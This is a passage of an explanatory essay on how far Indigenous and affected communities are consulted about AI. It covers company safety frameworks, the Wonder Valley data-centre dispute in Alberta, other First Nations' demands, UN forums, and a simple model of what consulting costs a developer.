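One interviewee, whose team had worked on a participatory project, said the team was told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. More money or better training would not have helped, because the company already knew what answer it wanted.

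Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and most of those who accepted were already interested in participation. Their coworkers may have done even less to involve the public, although an interviewee at a large company could also have been unaware of another team's project. Everyone interviewed worked in Europe or North America, and the questions were about the public in general, not Indigenous institutions.

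Companies have become somewhat more open since then. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked roughly 1,000 people how a chatbot should behave and published an account of it, but the companies still decided what to do with the answers.

### What can stop a model's release

Many leading developers now publish safety frameworks. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and a threshold at which the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Silva and Oduro note that companies write these frameworks internally, without consulting communities. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they deal with safety in the narrow sense.

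Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. If a model gave Black users consistently worse help with housing or job applications, a company could release it without breaking its framework. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which requires review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

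These exceptions are limited. A review can end in approval, and Silva and Oduro don't say whether anyone from an affected community sits on NVIDIA's committee. The word "unlawful" could also leave people out. In a country that doesn't prohibit caste discrimination, a hiring tool that rejected Dalit applicants might not trigger a review.

Developers can reasonably argue for keeping discrimination out of these frameworks. They can test before release whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but its error rate among Aboriginal patients depends on the clinic, the microphone and the software around it. They can still test some things in advance, such as a speech model's error rate for each dialect. Suppose a model gets 8 per cent of words wrong overall. The developer could decide not to sell it for medical use if the rate for any listed dialect exceeded 12 per cent. Someone would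 have to choose the dialects and the limit, and patients who speak those dialects would have useful advice on both.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. President Trump and six technology chiefs also signed a voluntary White House accord, which according to the Associated Press covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these commitments reserves a place for affected communities. Embedded evaluators could see confidential records that a community panel would probably never get, and they could ask community members to help interpret them. But they would not be required to ask, and a community that disagreed with the evaluators would have no power to stop a release.

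### Wonder Valley and the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation

Wonder Valley is a planned data-centre complex in northern Alberta, Canada, backed by the television investor Kevin O'Leary. It would cost $70 billion and use up to 7.5 gigawatts of power. The site is in the traditional territory of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, about 130 kilometres from its reserve, according to TechRadar's *Canadian professor warns massive new data center would release 23 Hiroshima-sized atomic*. The Nation has about 4,000 members, who hold hunting, fishing and trapping rights under Treaty 8.

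Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that might harm their treaty rights. The more serious the possible harm, the more thorough the consultation must be. The duty does not give Indigenous peoples a veto, and it falls on governments, not on companies such as O'Leary Digital.

The dispute is largely about whether Alberta arranged the project to avoid this duty. The province transferred the site, formerly Crown land, to the Municipal District of Greenview. Appel, in *O'Leary data centre faces setback in court*, dates the transfer to 2021 and says the Nation objected, while Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026) dates it to 2024. The province typically consults First Nations before selling Crown land, as Canada's National Observer's *'Absolute failure'* (2026) explains. Because the municipality is the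 seller, the Nation says it has not been properly consulted on the sale.

The water licence raised a similar problem. In 2023 the municipality applied to take 24 million cubic metres a year, the amount the finished complex would need. According to Appel, the province said this would require consultation with the Nation, but in February 2024 it issued a preliminary certificate without notifying the Nation. That November the municipality applied for six million cubic metres instead. The province's Aboriginal Consultation Office decided that the smaller amount did not trigger the duty to consult, and the province granted the licence in April 2025.

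If officials judged every application separately, the municipality could in principle apply for six million cubic metres four times and get all 24 million without consultation. Alberta could reply that a small first phase does less harm and that it can still consult on later phases. But refusing a company more water becomes harder once it has spent billions on the first phase.

Chief Sheldon Sunshine learned of the project through social media when the public did, he told CTV News in *First Nation says it wasn't consulted on Wonder Valley AI data centre*. Paul Palandjian, an O'Leary Digital executive, had written to ask for a meeting a few days before the December 2024 announcement, and they met in January. Sunshine says Palandjian told him there was "no project" yet and promised more information, which never came. The province then offered a 30-minute video call, according to CBC's *First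 Nation to get in-person meeting with Alberta after cancelling virtual discussion*. Sunshine cancelled it, and officials began arranging an in-person meeting. In April, the month the province granted the water licence, officials also told him the data centre was a "non-project".

The Nation has since tried several legal routes. The table shows where they stood in late November 2026.

| Nation's request | Result |
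|---|---|
| Appeal against the water licence | Rejected in April 2026 because the tribunal found the Nation not "directly affected" |
| Court review of the water licence | Hearing due in December 2026 |
| Court review of the decision not to require an environmental impact assessment | Filed in September 2026 |
| Court review of the consultation on the wider project | Filed in October 2026 |
| Federal environmental assessment | Under consideration |

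In December 2025, O'Leary Digital asked the court to throw out the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation's request for a review because the Nation had not served it with the papers in time. In April 2026, the tribunal dismissed the Nation's appeal over Wonder Valley's water (Zwick, 2026, *First Nation's appeal on Wonder Valley water dismissed*). In August, a judge ruled that the company wasn't "directly affected" either. It had shown the court only five of the 59 pages of its purchase agreement, and its claim to the licence was "both contingent and speculative". The company has appealed (Walker, 2026, *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front to Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation's water licence challenge*).

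By October 2026, Alberta was consulting the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation on the wider Wonder Valley project, but at the lowest level. The Nation had 15 working days to respond to the plans, according to HeadTopics' *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation Sues Alberta Over Wonder Valley Data Centre*. That is very little time for a small government to find engineers and hydrologists and have them check a $70 billion project.

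Alberta denies giving the Wonder Valley project special treatment. The province decided that the project needed no provincial impact assessment because of existing water and power systems, though other assessments must come before any permits (CBC News, *AI data centre proposed by Kevin O'Leary exempt from Alberta environmental impact assessment*, 2026). Technology minister Nate Glubish added that data centres and gas power stations are known technologies with foreseeable effects.

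That argument is weaker for a site of this size. At full power the complex would use 65.7 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three-quarters of what the province used in 2025. Robert Davies, a physicist hired by the Nation, estimated that it would release as much heat each day as 23 Hiroshima bombs. The computers would account for about ten of those, since 7.5 gigawatts is 6.5 × 10¹⁴ joules a day and the bomb released about 6.3 × 10¹³. The rest is presumably waste heat from generating the power with gas. Davies called his figure a first-order estimate and has not shown how much the surrounding land would warm, which an impact assessment could investigate.

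The Nation's objections have kept its court case going and brought the project to federal regulators' attention, but so far they have not changed the project itself. In late November it was still planned at 7.5 gigawatts, and the water licence was still in effect. Alberta has introduced tighter rules on noise, light, water and waste heat, but these apply to all large data centres, and legal experts consider them insufficient for this one, according to HeadTopics' *O'Leary Digital Wonder Valley Faces Scrutiny Over Data Centre Policies*. The company says it will cooperate with a federal assessment if Ottawa requires one.

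Even a court victory may not change much. In May 2026 a judge ruled for the Nation in a separate case, finding that Alberta had a duty to consult First Nations about a petition to leave Canada. Premier Danielle Smith promised to appeal and meanwhile added a question on separation to an October referendum, according to Global News' *Alberta First Nation in court over massive proposed 'Wonder Valley' AI data centre*.

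### Communities that set their own terms

The Standing Buffalo Dakota Nation in Saskatchewan has asked Bell Canada for more than consultation on an AI data centre near Regina. Bell was already building the centre, on land the Nation regards as unceded Dakota territory, when the Nation wrote to the company on 2 October 2026. According to Global News' *First Nation demands more info on Bell AI data centre near Regina*, the Nation wants Bell to seek a permit from it and meet its Elders oversight committee. The Nation also asked for baseline studies, details of the cooling system and plans for worn-out equipment, and gave Bell 30 days to engage or provide the documents.

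A permit from the Nation would turn consent into an ordinary administrative procedure, with an application, a reviewing body and a decision. However, Bell might ignore the procedure. The company replied that it was committed to engagement and would provide information "through the appropriate processes", but it did not agree to apply.

Other communities have chosen to use AI. In the Katukina/Kaxinawá reserve in Brazil, Indigenous agroforestry agents use it to fight deforestation, according to Grist. A forecasting tool from Microsoft and the Brazilian non-profit Imazon ranks the reserve among the five most at risk. Siã Shanenawa, one of the reserve's 21 agents, said people are safer when they can detect intruders, logging, hunting and fires. In Chad, Indigenous herders combine their own maps with satellite data and predictive tools to prepare for drought.

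These communities help decide how to use AI on their own land, which is a deployment decision even if they had no part in building the model. They can also stop using a tool that doesn't help. The Brazilian example shows that some people want such tools, but Grist gives no figures on whether illegal clearing has fallen. Monitoring with drones and satellite images may also reveal sacred sites, so a community needs control over who sees the results.

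Money also limits these choices. Lars Ailo Bongo, who leads the Sámi AI Lab in Norway, told Grist that some Sámi developers want to build models suited to Sámi needs, but Sámi organisations can't afford to hire them. He fears that Indigenous peoples will become small minority partners in projects that outsiders fund. A Sámi institution could then veto a poor product but still lack the means to build a better one.

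### What the United Nations has decided

Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, the Chadian activist who objected to a human-centred view of AI risk, wrote a study on AI and environmental protection that went before the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues in April 2026. According to Grist, she describes how AI can help communities detect illegal mining, fires and polluted water, but also warns that data centres and mining for their hardware can lead to land-grabbing, overuse of water and damage to land. She wants governments to prevent these harms and respect Indigenous rights. The Forum advises other UN bodies and cannot compel governments or companies to act.

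The UN set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss cooperation and share good practice, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs then published a summary of the discussions and of points on which views were converging, but it creates no duty to consult anyone.

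Indigenous peoples had little presence even in those discussions. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* calls them "insufficiently represented". According to the same organisation's *FINAL REPORT MAP AI Event*, co-chair Ambassador López acknowledged that they were among those missing and partly blamed language barriers. She urged participants to organise so that these groups could attend next time. Translation would help, but it wouldn't give Indigenous peoples' own institutions a vote.

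Ibrahim did attend, and in her interview with Obara afterwards she said that no AI system, policy or infrastructure project affecting Indigenous peoples should proceed without their free, prior and informed consent. She would apply this rule to everything from mining minerals to using AI tools in a community. She also wants impact assessments for AI infrastructure and a way for communities to challenge or remove harmful representations of themselves. Governments could adopt impact assessments fairly easily, since many already require them for mines and dams, but consent for any system that affects a people would be much harder to define.

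A week after the Dialogue, the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples held its own panel on AI, where the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus presented a statement, *EMRIP19* (2026). UN DESA notes that the General Assembly adopted a resolution in 2024 calling for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Indigenous representatives can therefore make their case at the UN, but national governments and companies still decide whether to give them power over a data centre or a model.

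### The cost of consulting and of not consulting

Staff at AI companies told Groves and colleagues that participation was expensive. Leaving people out can also be expensive, though the clearest evidence comes from mining. In July 2024, British Columbia decided that the KSM project, a planned copper, gold and silver mine, had made enough progress to keep its environmental approval. In June 2026, a judge found that the province had failed to consult the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation properly.

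In November the judge confirmed that she had quashed the decision and that the province owed the Nation deep consultation. According to the Nation's account in Investing News Network's *B.C. Supreme Court Confirms Seabridge's KSM Substantial Start Determination Quashed*, the province must make a genuine effort to accommodate the Nation's concerns, not just receive a written submission. This consultation has no fixed end date. The neighbouring Gitxsan nation also withdrew its support for the mine until proper consultation takes place.

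A developer that cares only about its schedule could compare the two risks as follows. Suppose consultation takes d months, and skipping it carries a probability p that a court will cancel the permit and set the project back D months. Consultation saves time on average if

p × D > d.

If consultation takes six months and a cancelled permit would delay the project by 24 months, the developer should consult whenever it thinks the chance of cancellation is above 25 per cent. This threshold leaves out harm to the First Nation, so the developer might take the risk even when the Nation has much more to lose.

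Nobody has good figures for how often courts cancel the permits of projects that skip consultation. The news covers cancelled permits, but mostly not the projects that skip consultation and never face a challenge. The law firm Fasken advises companies to engage with Indigenous nations early to reduce legal risk. That is probably sound advice, though the firm also sells help with such consultations.

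Wonder Valley shows how hard it is to measure the effects of leaving people out. If Alberta had consulted the Nation for a full year after the November 2024 application, it would have finished in November 2025. Instead, the court was due to consider in December 2026 whether the province should have consulted at all. But the licence remained in force during the dispute, and O'Leary Digital said in an August letter to Sunshine that it had not decided to go ahead. The lack of consultation has led to litigation, but it may not have delayed construction.

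Releasing a model is different because a company usually needs no permit that a court could cancel. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that five years of bad headlines had not affected their company's share price or revenue. If that is typical, p is close to zero for a chatbot, and a company that cares only about its schedule will skip consultation unless a contract, a public buyer or a law imposes a penalty.
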